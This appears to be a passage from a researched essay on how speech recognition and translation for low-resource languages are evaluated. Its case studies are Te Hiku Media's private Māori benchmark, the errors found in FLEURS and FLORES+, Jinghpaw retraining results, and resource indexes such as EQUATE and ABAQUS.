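The test recordings affect the results as much as the threshold does. For more than 1,000 of the languages, they include an older collection called MMS-lab, which consists mainly of religious readings with clean sound and only a handful of speakers per language. Keren and colleagues note that this collection largely determines their results by language. The largest model's character error rate averages 1.9% on MMS-lab, compared with 22.6% on the languages new to the project, which volunteers and paid speakers recorded in more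 natural conditions. These two groups differ in language as well as style of speech, but another experiment separates the two factors better by using thirteen languages that appear in both the new recordings and the older collections. Training on the older recordings, most of them clean readings, did not prepare a model well for natural speech in the same languages. Its error rate on the new recordings was 39.5%, and adding new material to its training cut this to 11.5%.

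*Faithful Transcription* (2025) reports a similar problem in endangered languages. Recognisers trained only on Bible recordings did much worse on everyday speech than the researchers had expected, and worse than those trained on other recordings that also differed from everyday speech. The paper calls for researchers to reassess results based only on Bible data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the paper on Meta's translation project for 1,600 languages, acknowledges that Bible translations cover few subjects and often use old, formal language. The team still trains and tests on them, alongside other sources, because they exist in over 2,000 languages and their verses can be matched across translations.

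### Independent tests in 2026

Several teams outside Meta have since tested the recognisers on languages they know well. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) used an hour of Mali's constitution, read by one man in a studio. In *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026) tested Puno Quechua, which has about 465,000 speakers in Peru. Raj and Conway (2026) tested Irish in *BlasBench*. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) covers one of the smallest models.

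| Language | Model size | Recordings | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bambara | 7 billion | Constitution, read in a studio | 62.6% | Diallo and colleagues |
| Irish | 7 billion | Common Voice | 30.7% | Raj and Conway |
| Irish | 7 billion | FLEURS | 39.1% | Raj and Conway |
| Pashto | 300 million | Common Voice | 45.1% | *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* |
| Pashto | 300 million | FLEURS | 48.0% | *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* |
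| Puno Quechua | 7 billion | Prepared sentences, read aloud | 26.6% | Huaman and colleagues |
| Puno Quechua | 7 billion | Unscripted speech | 11.1% | Huaman and colleagues |
| Puno Quechua | 7 billion | Radio and social media | 23.7% | Huaman and colleagues |

In Bambara, the large model ranked tenth of 37 systems. Two groups that build Bambara speech recognisers made eight of the nine systems ranked above it. One of those eight systems was about a sixtieth of the large model's size and had a word error rate of 48.3%. The rankings should be treated with caution because several of the researchers belong to the organisations that made the leading systems, but they have published the test for others to use.

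For Irish, which system performs better depends on the test set. Microsoft's commercial service had a word error rate of 22.2% on Common Voice, better than Meta's model, but 57.5% on FLEURS, much worse than Meta's. Hardt found that rankings in image recognition carry over from one test set to another, but here the ranking reversed.

The best evidence for the usefulness of Omnilingual ASR comes from work on Puno Quechua. Huaman and colleagues found that its large model was more accurate on radio and social media recordings than any system they had trained, but it needs about 30 GB of memory. They used it to draft transcripts for 30 hours of untranscribed, unscripted speech, then used those drafts to help train a much smaller model. This cut the small model's word error rate on unscripted speech from 13.6% to 3.15%. The small model needs about 2 GB of memory and came within four points of the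 large model on the radio and social media recordings. The test sets were small, with 16 minutes of unscripted speech and 16 minutes of radio and social media, and Meta's training data may have included some of the test recordings, since both teams drew on Common Voice.

Schools in the region teach almost entirely in Spanish, so most speakers of Puno Quechua can't read or write it, and even a near-perfect transcript from the small model is of little direct use to them. The team hopes people will be able to talk to software instead of typing, and it plans to work on voice input for phones, but it has not yet tested whether voice input helps anyone. Health workers in Nigeria use Meta's system for Hausa transcripts in community clinics, in the hope of better records and care, according to Keren and colleagues, who report no results.

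### What the scores do well, and what they leave unknown

Defenders of accuracy scores can argue first that they save time and money. Diallo and colleagues acknowledge that judgement by native speakers has its advocates, but note that it is slow and expensive. They used one hour of checked recordings to compare 37 systems, most of whose developers had previously published results only on their own private tests. Microsoft's *Paza* project runs a leaderboard of 52 models across 39 African languages. Anyone can repeat such a test on a new model without calling the speakers back. Repeating a test does not make its recordings more relevant, though, and Diallo and colleagues say that their own test gives little insight into ordinary Bambara speech, with its background noise, informal words and frequent French.

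Scores also show which languages have been neglected. Every version of OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate above 100% in both Bambara and Irish. Given one Bambara sentence, one version produced a string of sixes and two others produced Arabic script. Advocates can take figures like these to a ministry or a funder. But the figures show only that a tool works badly, not whether speakers want a better one or would rather spend the money on a dictionary or a teacher's salary.

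The third argument is that a benchmark for a neglected language will bring researchers to that language because, as Khanuja and colleagues emphasise, researchers work on what their field measures. This is presumably one aim of the shared task on speech recognition for Indigenous languages of South America, announced in LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation* (2026), since many teams tackle the same problem in a shared task. But Keren and colleagues observe that improving recognition for a small language rarely changes the results on widely used benchmarks, so researchers may see the work as less publishable. And when a benchmark does attract researchers, they work on whatever it contains, which for hundreds of languages is clean recordings of people reading scripture.

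Critics have the most trouble answering the argument that scores set a minimum standard. If a tool produces a transcript made of sixes, a score can rule it out within minutes, without any need to interview the community.

It is hard to say how accurate speech recognition must be to be useful. Diallo and colleagues set the maximum word error rate at about 10% for transcription services and 15% for voice assistants, and suggest that at 47% correcting a draft may take longer than typing. These are industry rules of thumb, not the results of trials with Bambara speakers. Researchers have timed the correction of drafts in Seneca, Ikema and Yan-nhangu, which provides better evidence about whether drafts save time. Searches of American news broadcasts worked well with 35% to 40% of the words wrong. Transcripts with the same error rate can also differ in usefulness. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech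 Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) grades transcripts from 1 to 4 partly by whether their errors would change the advice a farmer receives. A language model assigns these grades, so they still need checking against the judgement of farmers or their advisers.

### Counting resources and readiness

Scores can identify tools that are too poor to use, but funders also want to know which languages to invest in. Two indexes from 2026 are meant to help them decide, and both are based mainly on counts of resources and conditions rather than on accuracy.

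In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. They also note that Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for television, in 2013, when Igbo and Somali had none. Their index, EQUATE, combines 29 features of each language and its speakers, covering technology, digital infrastructure, and social and economic conditions. Experts from around the world set the weights through a survey.

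EQUATE measures readiness, meaning whether the conditions for building language technology exist. Occhini and colleagues stress that a model's presence on Hugging Face shows that somebody made an effort, not that the model works. Because readiness is different from need, a government that funds the readiest languages first will get working tools sooner but may pass over communities with poor internet access and few schools, some of which might gain the most. It also can't learn from the experts' weights which of those communities want the tools.

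*ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource. Models account for 25% of the score, text collections and benchmarks for about 21% each, parallel translations for 17%, and grammars and dictionaries for 8% each. Almost three-quarters of the languages score below 10, and more than half of those score zero. Like EQUATE, ABAQUS counts claimed coverage, so a language earns credit if a model's developers list it, regardless of how well the model handles it. Omnilingual MT's developers, for example, list 1,681 languages.

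ABAQUS gives benchmarks a special role because, Massoud and Ahmadi write, any claim to support a language is "fundamentally unverifiable" without one. This is true for a researcher comparing models from a distance, and it is a good argument for having at least one test in every language whose speakers want technology. It is less true for the speakers, who can try the tool on their own sentences. The index has no measure of use or demand, so their verdict would not affect it, and a community that has decided against machine translation can score zero, as can one that has waited years for it.

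## Māori speech recognition and a benchmark made by a tribal radio station

Te Hiku Media, a charitable radio station that belongs to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, built its own benchmark for Māori speech recognition. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), the station's staff report that their speech recogniser improved on this benchmark while getting worse on FLEURS.

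### Why the station built a speech recogniser

Māori has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, after repeated attempts since the late nineteenth century to replace it with English. In the 1990s the station began to broadcast interviews with elders who had grown up speaking Māori, in a segment called *Te Hāora o te Reo Māori* ("the Māori language hour"). The stories interested listeners, but the main purpose was to let people hear how the elders spoke. The interviews are now part of the largest archive in the tribal radio network. A recording needs a transcript before anyone can search it for a name or topic, and people asked the station for transcripts of the archive and for captions.

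The staff wanted to train a recogniser only on recordings they had permission to use, so they collected their own. The Northern Advocate reported at the time that volunteers read sentences displayed on a website and saved each recording if it sounded good. The station also offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. According to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (helentodd, 2022), the station had 310 hours of speech with matching text within ten days, and one educator recorded 4,000 phrases. The station promised contributors that they would still own their audio.

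The first recogniser, trained on nearly 400 hours of such recordings, handled only Māori. Speakers often switch between Māori and English, so the team then trained a bilingual model from scratch. It has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the large versions of OpenAI's Whisper and 1,000 million for Meta's older multilingual recogniser, MMS. The team reasoned that a small model could compete if it had good data and only two languages to learn. By 2024 the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, 2024). Some of the new material came from the archive. One person transcribed each recording, and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript.

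### Errors in the Māori part of FLEURS

Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori sentences and recordings in FLEURS as they would a student's work. They heard only four speakers, two with good pronunciation and two with poor. Much of the grammar followed English sentence structure, with mistakes typical of beginner to intermediate learners. The translator had used *taumaha* for heavy traffic, but the word describes something physically or emotionally heavy, and Māori has other words for congestion. Many words had an incorrect macron (the bar that marks a long vowel), such as *ēngari* for *engari* ("but").

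Some readers also misread their sentences. One sentence begins "I ētahi wā ka tino hiahia te kaiako" (roughly, "sometimes the teacher really wants"), but the reader says "E ētahi wā kia tino haehae kē kaiako". Duncan and colleagues quote fifteen words of this sentence, and the reader gets five wrong. A recogniser that transcribed the reader exactly would therefore have a word error rate (WER) of 33% on those words.

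The subject matter had little to do with Māori life. Duncan and colleagues found only four mentions of Māori people, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The language was formal throughout, unlike everyday conversation.

The audit gives examples of errors but no count, so a reader can't tell how common they are. The auditors were also promoting their own test, but anyone who knows Māori can check the examples because FLEURS is public. The audit may cover only part of the collection, because Duncan and colleagues count 421 different sentences, while *Fleurs-SLU* (2025), a newer benchmark built on FLEURS, includes 996 Māori items.

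Companies and developers still use the Māori recordings in FLEURS. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* advertises a commercial recogniser and gives the product's WER on FLEURS as 3.1% in the text but 15.6% in a table. The same table gives 36.5% for a large version of Whisper. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori*, a smaller model trained and tested on FLEURS, has a WER of 30.5%. A model trained on these recordings can learn to match mispronounced speech to faulty text, and can then score better for doing so when it is tested on them.

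### How the station made its own test

The station's benchmark, Te Taumata, has six sub-tests and contains about ten and a half hours of speech. Most of the speech is interviews and other conversation, in which people interrupt each other and often answer with a single word.

The most important sub-test, Native Sound, consists of recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, who mainly learned Māori in homes without English influence. The staff chose some who had spoken publicly, in education, broadcasting or politics, and others who spoke the informal language of the home. Two more sub-tests cover contemporary Māori, one with people who learned it as children and the other with second-language learners. Another two cover bilingual speech, with 13 speakers recorded mainly at meetings and community gatherings. Ten of the 13 are men, because men usually do most of the speaking at such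 events. The last sub-test has eight speakers of New Zealand English, whose accent most English recognisers have not learned.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

Te Taumata clearly has a wider range of speakers. The vocabulary figures are weaker evidence because FLEURS repeats each sentence about three times. Without those repeats, Te Taumata has about eight times as much text as FLEURS, and longer texts contain more different words.

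Native Sound ranks first because the station's main aim is to restore the way native speakers sounded. Duncan and colleagues describe the elders' speech as something for second-language learners to aspire to. They also write that the most likely users of the technology are second-language learners and younger first-language speakers, whose speech does not rank first. The ranking still makes sense for an archive, because a learner who wants captions on an old interview needs a recogniser that understands the elder. For dictating a message, the learner would do better with a recogniser that ranked second-language speech first.

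### How the scores moved on the two tests

Since the first version, the recogniser's WER has fallen from 27% to 10% on the station's test sentences. Several changes could explain the improvement, including a different model design and over twelve times as much training data. Duncan and colleagues compared two versions and found that recognition of Native Sound had improved, while recognition of first-language contemporary speech and bilingual speech had become slightly worse. They accepted those losses because the community prioritised Native Sound.

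A hypothetical example shows how such a priority can reverse the choice between two versions.

| Word error rate | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Native sound | 20% | 15% |
| Contemporary Māori | 8% | 10% |
| Bilingual speech | 18% | 22% |
| New Zealand English | 10% | 11% |
| Average, all four weighted equally | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Average, half the weight on native sound | 16.0% | 14.7% |

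The older version is better with equal weights, but the newer one is better if native sound has more than about 32% of the weight. Pooling all the words in the benchmark still imposes weights, which then depend partly on what the station happened to have in its archive.

The Native Sound result comes from only four elders, so one who is hard to transcribe could change it considerably, as single speakers did in the Fongbe experiments. Duncan and colleagues give no error bars and don't say whether the training data included other recordings of the four elders. If it did, the recogniser may be less accurate for elders whose voices weren't in that data.

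The recogniser got worse on FLEURS as it improved on Native Sound. Duncan and colleagues describe the decline as progressive, but their charts include only two versions of the station's model, too few to show a trend.

### Possible reasons for the decline on FLEURS

Duncan and colleagues suggest that the lack of native-sounding speech in FLEURS could explain the decline, and take this as further evidence that the test is unfit for their purpose. It could explain why progress on the elders' recordings didn't improve accuracy on FLEURS, but not why accuracy on FLEURS fell.

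The errors in FLEURS don't easily explain the decline either. If the reference has *ēngari*, every version that correctly writes *engari* is penalized equally. Such errors limit how good a score can get, but they make it worse from one version to the next only if the older version matched them more often. That could happen if, for example, the older version tended to produce the expected sentence while the newer one transcribed what the reader actually said.

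Changes in the training data are at least as plausible an explanation. The first recordings came from volunteers reading sentences aloud, as the speakers in FLEURS do, and the station later added conversation from its archive. It also added a lot of English. A small model that learns a second language and a new style of speech may lose some accuracy on formal Māori read aloud, even if the test is perfect.

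Results in other languages support this possibility. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) gave existing recognisers further training on fifty languages and tested them in Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona, on both FLEURS and other recordings. The two tests ranked the retrained models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Four models that had already been good at these languages did worse on FLEURS after the extra training. The paper attributes this to the models losing some of what they already knew as they trained on fifty languages. FLEURS can therefore be a good guide in some languages, and a model's score on it can fall for reasons unrelated to faulty references.

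Correcting the Māori references, removing the misread recordings and scoring both versions again would show whether errors in FLEURS caused the decline or the newer version is worse at formal read speech. Duncan and colleagues do not report such a test. Worse performance on read speech might not matter to the station, whose archive consists largely of interviews, but it would matter to a newsroom that wanted to transcribe scripted bulletins.

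Even without one, their case against using FLEURS to choose a Māori recogniser is strong, because the test has only four speakers, little Māori subject matter and some incorrect reference transcripts. Their case against accuracy scores in general is much weaker, because they measure progress on Te Taumata by the same word error rate that researchers use on FLEURS. They changed the speech being tested and the relative importance of its parts. Developers of general-purpose recognisers would accept some of this. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of speech recognisers, starts from the premise that neither a single dataset nor word error rate alone is enough.

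### When a lower error rate came with worse transcripts

Another episode at the station is better evidence that WER itself can mislead. Leoni and colleagues describe how the station decides whether to release a new version. Three or four data scientists and engineers examine the scores, two or three language specialists read the transcripts, and then they all meet to discuss what they found.

The existing recogniser dropped text whenever a second person started to speak. To fix this, the specialists prepared an hour of test material from radio news, and the engineers joined recordings of different speakers for training. The new version had a lower word error rate, but the specialists found that it could no longer handle a feature of the local dialect.

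Many native speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*. They say *hakarongo* but write *whakarongo* ("to listen"). Earlier versions of the recogniser had spelled such words correctly, but the new version did so inconsistently. It turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which combines "dance" and "forward" and makes no sense. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists would have released it with that fault, since either word could be grammatical. But they refused, whatever its WER, to release a recogniser that misspelled words spoken with the region's own pronunciation.

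The team suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English it had recently added, in which the letter *h* is often pronounced, as in "happy". It added about 90 hours of crowd-sourced Māori with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial code-switching (speech that alternates between the two languages). This solved the problem, and WER fell further.

In this case, WER improved while specialists judged the recogniser less useful, although they based that judgement on reading transcripts rather than watching anyone use the tool. Leoni and colleagues also don't report how much WER had improved in the rejected version. It would be sensible for the benchmark to measure the share of *wh* words that the recogniser spells correctly and require a minimum before each release, but only someone who knew the dialect and had read the transcripts would have thought to count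 those words. In the end, the version that satisfied the specialists also had the best WER.

### Why the benchmark is private

Duncan and colleagues do not publish Te Taumata. They say they made it primarily for their own language community and want to protect that community's sovereignty. In the recordings, elders talk about their childhoods, their experience of war and forgotten plants that people once used to relieve pain. If the recordings were public, the station could do little to stop a company from training models on them.

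OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, as Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Te Hiku staff objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask who gave the makers of FLEURS and Whisper access to Indigenous data and the right to build on it and release the result. According to a summary of their post by Best of AI, they trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English, and its word error rate improved significantly. They said they would not use such a model in production, for ethical reasons. They objected to how OpenAI had obtained the recordings, so a better score could not have changed their decision.

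The station releases its own recogniser under a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, which allows use of the data only for the benefit of Māori people. In an interview with the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, compares losing data to losing land. In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands and that people should care for it as a living treasure rather than own it (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

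Keeping Te Taumata private also has a technical advantage, since developers elsewhere can't tune their systems to its recordings. But outsiders can't examine it as the station's staff examined FLEURS. Without the station's cooperation, they can't find out whether its reference transcripts contain mistakes or whether it favours the station's own recogniser. The staff wrote the test, built the tool and reported the result, so outsiders must take their claim of progress largely on trust.

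The station could reduce this problem without giving up the recordings. It could score other developers' systems on its own server, as the FLORES team did with the sentences it withheld, or let an auditor it trusts examine a sample on its premises. It already scores Whisper and MMS on Te Taumata, and Duncan and colleagues say they share tools and benchmarks with others working on Māori speech recognition who contact them.

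### Other dialects and the work since 2024

Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Taumata favours Māori as spoken in the far north, and they plan to add other dialects. As the *wh* episode shows, a recogniser that has learned one region's pronunciation may fail on another's in ways the benchmark cannot detect.

Two other organisations have announced plans to try the recogniser on different material, but neither announcement reports results. In March 2024, the University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) announced a trial at the Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound to test the tool on different regional dialects and recording qualities. In September 2024, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, agreed to supply the station with recordings. Its *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions, which rule out financial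 gain and any reuse that the two sides have not agreed to. They also include a review of whether the tools handle dialects better and transcribe accurately, "in particular for names no longer in use".

The station's public accuracy figure has changed little. Scoop (2024) reported 92%, and Telkom University (2026), reposting a May 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article, gives 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. Neither report identifies the test used. If accuracy means the share of words the recogniser gets right, it gets more than twice the share of words wrong in bilingual speech as in Māori. That difference matters for transcribing community meetings, where much of the switching between languages happens.

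The same article describes a separate project at the University of Waikato to make a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Its leader, Te Taka Keegan, told Te Ao Māori News (2026) that a single general form of Māori leaves out some of the language's richness. The team used less than eight hours of recordings of one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, and reports a WER of 6.78%. It also had a professional evaluator rate the voice for naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness, and asked 68 fluent speakers to tell it apart from the real one. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Instead of releasing the voice publicly, the researchers are discussing with Katipa's three *iwi* (tribes) how the *iwi* can become its guardians.

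## Jinghpaw translation on a global test set and on everyday text

FLEURS, the speech test on which the Māori recogniser got worse, takes its sentences from the translation test set FLORES. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, found a similar conflict in translation. They retrained a translator for Jinghpaw, a language of Kachin State in Myanmar, and it improved on folktales and dialogue while its score on FLORES+ fell by almost half. FLORES+ is the current version of FLORES, maintained by a group of researchers called the Open Language Data Initiative. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues also had native speakers count the errors in the test set, a step missing from the Māori audit.

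### Checking 50 sentences in four languages

One native speaker each of Jinghpaw, Asante Twi, South Azerbaijani and Japanese compared FLORES+ translations with the English originals. All four were fluent in English and had some translation experience. They used the error categories and severity grades that the makers of FLORES had given their own reviewers. The work was so slow that the team stopped after the first 50 sentences.

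| Language | Correct sentences | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw | 1 of 50 | 13 | 40% | 70.9% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 of 50 | 1 | 64% | 85.8% |
| Asante Twi | 27 of 50 | 0 | 70% | 94.1% |
| Japanese | 34 of 50 | 4 | 76% | 83.4% |

A critical error makes a translation unfit for use. In one English sentence, the police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, translated back into English, the police tell people "to organize the houses that blocked the way".

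The quality score gives three points to a correct sentence, two to one with a minor error, one to one with a major error and none to one with a critical error. It then divides the total by the maximum:

Quality = (3C + 2m + M) / 3N

Here C is the number of correct sentences, m the number with minor errors, M the number with major errors, and N the total number of sentences. For Jinghpaw, the published figures imply 21 sentences with minor errors and 15 with major ones, so the score is (3 + 42 + 15) / 150, or 40%.

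The makers of FLORES required a score of at least 90% but did not explain how they calculated it, so Taguchi and colleagues devised this formula. It is harsh, since a translation with one minor error in every sentence would score only 67%. Their second formula deducts one point for a minor error, five for a major one and ten for a critical one, then divides by the number of words. Jinghpaw scores 70.9% on it, and Asante Twi passes the 90% mark. The gap between the required 90% and Jinghpaw's 40% therefore exaggerates how far the Jinghpaw set falls short of the FLORES standard. The 13 critical errors, about one for every four sentences checked, are better evidence because they don't depend on either formula.

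Each language had only one checker, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors, and the checker reported consistent mistakes with an invisible character that keeps a vowel from joining the next letter. Use of this character varies in written South Azerbaijani, so another speaker might have accepted many of those sentences. Differences in preference are much less likely to explain an error like the mention of houses in a sentence about traffic.

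### Pit stops and the season of spring

Some of the difficulty came from the English text. The Jinghpaw checker knew of no widely accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing, a "net point" in tennis or a "goal" in football. Jinghpaw also has no native word for "spring", because Kachin State has a tropical to subtropical climate without four seasons. Even the Japanese checker had never come across the term "co-driver".

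A translator who meets such a word has to borrow it, describe it or use the nearest equivalent. Suppose the reference describes a pit stop as a halt to repair the car, while a translation system borrows the English term. A Jinghpaw racing fan might prefer the borrowed term, but it wouldn't count toward the BLEU score because it doesn't match the reference. Long sentences cause a similar problem. The checkers for Jinghpaw and Asante Twi often had to split an English sentence into several to make the translation read naturally, but a system that keeps the English structure may match a stiff reference better than one that splits the sentence.

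Taguchi and colleagues recommend that future tests use less specialised sentences that assume less knowledge of the English-speaking world. That would make the references more reliable, but the test would be a poorer guide for anyone who wants to read international news in Jinghpaw. Such news will still cover elections, court cases and motor races, whether or not the language has settled words for them.

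### Retraining a translator on folktales

For the translation experiment, the team started with two models from Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) project, which also produced the 200-language version of FLORES. One has 600 million parameters and the other 1.3 billion. The team trained them further on three kinds of Jinghpaw text with English translations:

- 38,113 sentences of folktales and accounts of Kachin culture and history, from the PARADISEC archive
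- 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary
- 121,081 sentence pairs from the web, which remained after the team had filtered about a million

They then tested the models on 743 other sentences from the folktale collections, 1,011 sentences from FLORES+ and 222 sentences of dialogue from a Jinghpaw textbook. The table gives the smaller model's BLEU scores, out of 100, for translation from Jinghpaw to English.

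| Further training | Folktales | FLORES+ | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 12.77 | 17.35 |
| Dictionary | 4.58 | 9.73 | 18.08 |
| Folktales | 12.58 | 5.91 | 22.41 |
| Folktales and dictionary | 12.55 | 6.04 | 22.30 |
| Folktales, dictionary and web | 12.86 | 6.88 | 23.35 |

The team retrained 16 models, one for each combination of two model sizes, two translation directions and four mixtures of training text. Each did better than the original model on folktales and dialogue but worse on FLORES+. A developer who relied on FLORES+ would have rejected all of them. The 16 results are not independent, since they share test sentences and much of their training text, but they make it unlikely that the reversal was due to chance in a single training run.

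The size of the drop depends on the metric. With all three kinds of training text, the smaller model's BLEU on FLORES+ fell by 46%, but its chrF++, which also credits partly correct words, fell by only 15%, from 35.47 to 30.03.

### Why the FLORES+ score fell

When a model translates from Jinghpaw to English, the faulty Jinghpaw sentences are the input and the original English sentences are the reference. A model that correctly translated the sentence about houses would lose points because the reference is about traffic. Retraining could therefore lower the score by making a model more faithful to the Jinghpaw, but this would explain a large drop only if the original model had often guessed the right English from faulty Jinghpaw.

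Narrow training is a simpler explanation. A model just trained on 38,000 sentences of stories may lose some of the vocabulary of news and travel guides, much as the Māori recogniser may have lost accuracy on formal speech. This fits the results in the table, where training on the dictionary's short, varied examples lowered the FLORES+ score by three points, while training on the folktales lowered it by almost seven.

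FLORES+ has two public parts, dev for development and devtest for final tests. The Jinghpaw speaker checked sentences from dev, but the reported scores come from devtest. The two parts can differ greatly in quality. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that native speakers corrected 63.4% of the Hausa sentences in dev but only 6.9% in devtest.

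As with Māori, rescoring the original and new models on corrected sentences would distinguish between the two explanations. If the original model still scored higher, it would be the better translator of that kind of text, and the FLORES+ ranking would have been correct.

### How much the gains show

The folktale result is the least surprising, because the training and test sentences come from the same collections. A model can improve on such a test by learning how these stories usually begin, which phrases recur and how their translator tends to word them in English. When the smaller model was trained on the dictionary alone, which doesn't teach these patterns, its folktale score rose by only about two points.

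The dialogues are a fairer test because the team used none of them for training, but there are only 222 sentences and the results are erratic. When the larger model translated into English, training on the folktales raised its dialogue score from 16.66 to 18.09, while training on the much smaller dictionary raised it to 24.57. The team reports no error bars. One linguist, Keita Kurabe, a co-author of the paper, produced the folktale collections, the dictionary and the textbook, so some of the improvement may come from learning the style of English in these resources.

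The original NLLB models do substantially worse on folktales than on FLORES+, as Taguchi and colleagues write. They say the same of dialogue, but the smaller model's BLEU into English was higher on dialogue (17.35) than on FLORES+ (12.77), while its chrF++ was slightly lower. Neither dialogue comparison means much, because textbook dialogue is simpler than news and easy sentences get higher scores.

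Nobody in the experiment used the translations for a real task. The scores suggest that a retrained model would be better for a student reading Kachin folktales and the original would be better for someone reading a Jinghpaw news report, but both readers might find the output too poor to help. Like the staff at Te Hiku Media, the team compared systems using the field's standard scores and changed only the text. Their results are a good reason not to choose between Jinghpaw translation models on FLORES+ scores alone, but they are not evidence that scores on well-chosen text would be misleading.

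### Earning points by copying names

Taguchi and colleagues also tested whether a system could score points on FLORES+ without translating. They had GPT-4o list the names in each English sentence, and used that list as the "translation" into every FLORES+ language written in the Latin alphabet. BLEU has a brevity penalty for translations shorter than the reference, which would multiply the score of a three-word list by about 0.003 if the reference had 20 words. To avoid the penalty, they added the word "dummy" 50 times to each list. The average BLEU was 0.29.

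The copied names were scored on a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, their score would be higher than the 0.26 that a professional translator scored against two references in the original BLEU trials. The padding makes a score that high impossible on that scale, because if a list contained ten words of names and all of them matched, only 10 of the 60 words in the output would be right, and BLEU could not exceed 0.17. The original 600-million-parameter model scored 9.68 when translating into Jinghpaw, over 30 times as much as the copied names.

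The test shows that copying names earns some BLEU points, as expected from how BLEU works. It doesn't show how much of a real system's score comes from names, because the 50 dummy words lower the test's score. A better estimate would come from removing the names from a real system's output and the references, then recalculating the score. Systems should also get some credit for names, since news readers need to know who was arrested and where.

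### Errors in other FLORES languages

Researchers still build on FLORES. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing translation scores, describes it as high-quality and carefully validated by native speakers. But a linguist who examined a random 57% of the Yoruba set found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks, according to *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022). The volunteers who worked with Abdulmumin and colleagues reviewed the sets for four languages and corrected every sentence they thought needed it.

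| Language | Corrected in the development part | Corrected in the final test part |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | no figure given | 8.2% |

Some errors were serious. In the Hausa translation, the American organisation Planned Parenthood became "planned parents", and many of the wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate, so the reviewers suspected that a translator had used machine translation. The current FLORES+ rules forbid contributors even to consult machine translations. But in three of the four languages, most sentences needed no correction, and many of the changes were to spelling, spacing or borrowed words. In the isiZulu sentences that needed correcting, the reviewers made about one edit for every four to six words. The Jinghpaw checker made about three edits for every four words. Jinghpaw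 appears to be one of the worst cases, although a checker who rewrites sentences freely will make more edits than one who changes as little as possible.

Abdulmumin and colleagues did not measure how their corrections changed any system's score. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, report that two later revisions had opposite effects on scores. In Norwegian Bokmål, revisers changed two-thirds of the sentences, often because the wording followed the English too closely, and systems then scored lower. Machine translation systems also tend to follow the English closely, so the old references had probably inflated their scores. In Standard Moroccan Tamazight, revisers corrected 36% of the sentences, and scores rose. Oktem, Farhi and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*, report that the gains were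 consistent across the systems they tested. Like the misspellings in the Māori part of FLEURS, errors of this kind can make every system's score too low without changing which system ranks first.

A reference translation may also be good but written for speakers of a different variety. About 1.8 million people in Mozambique speak Xichangana, which shares a language code with the Tsonga of South Africa, and FLORES+ contained only the South African variety. Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026), in *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, had native speakers translate the same sentences into Xichangana, then scored the same machine translations against both sets of references. On spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into pieces of words, Google's output scored 22.42 against the Tsonga references and 7.11 against the Xichangana ones.

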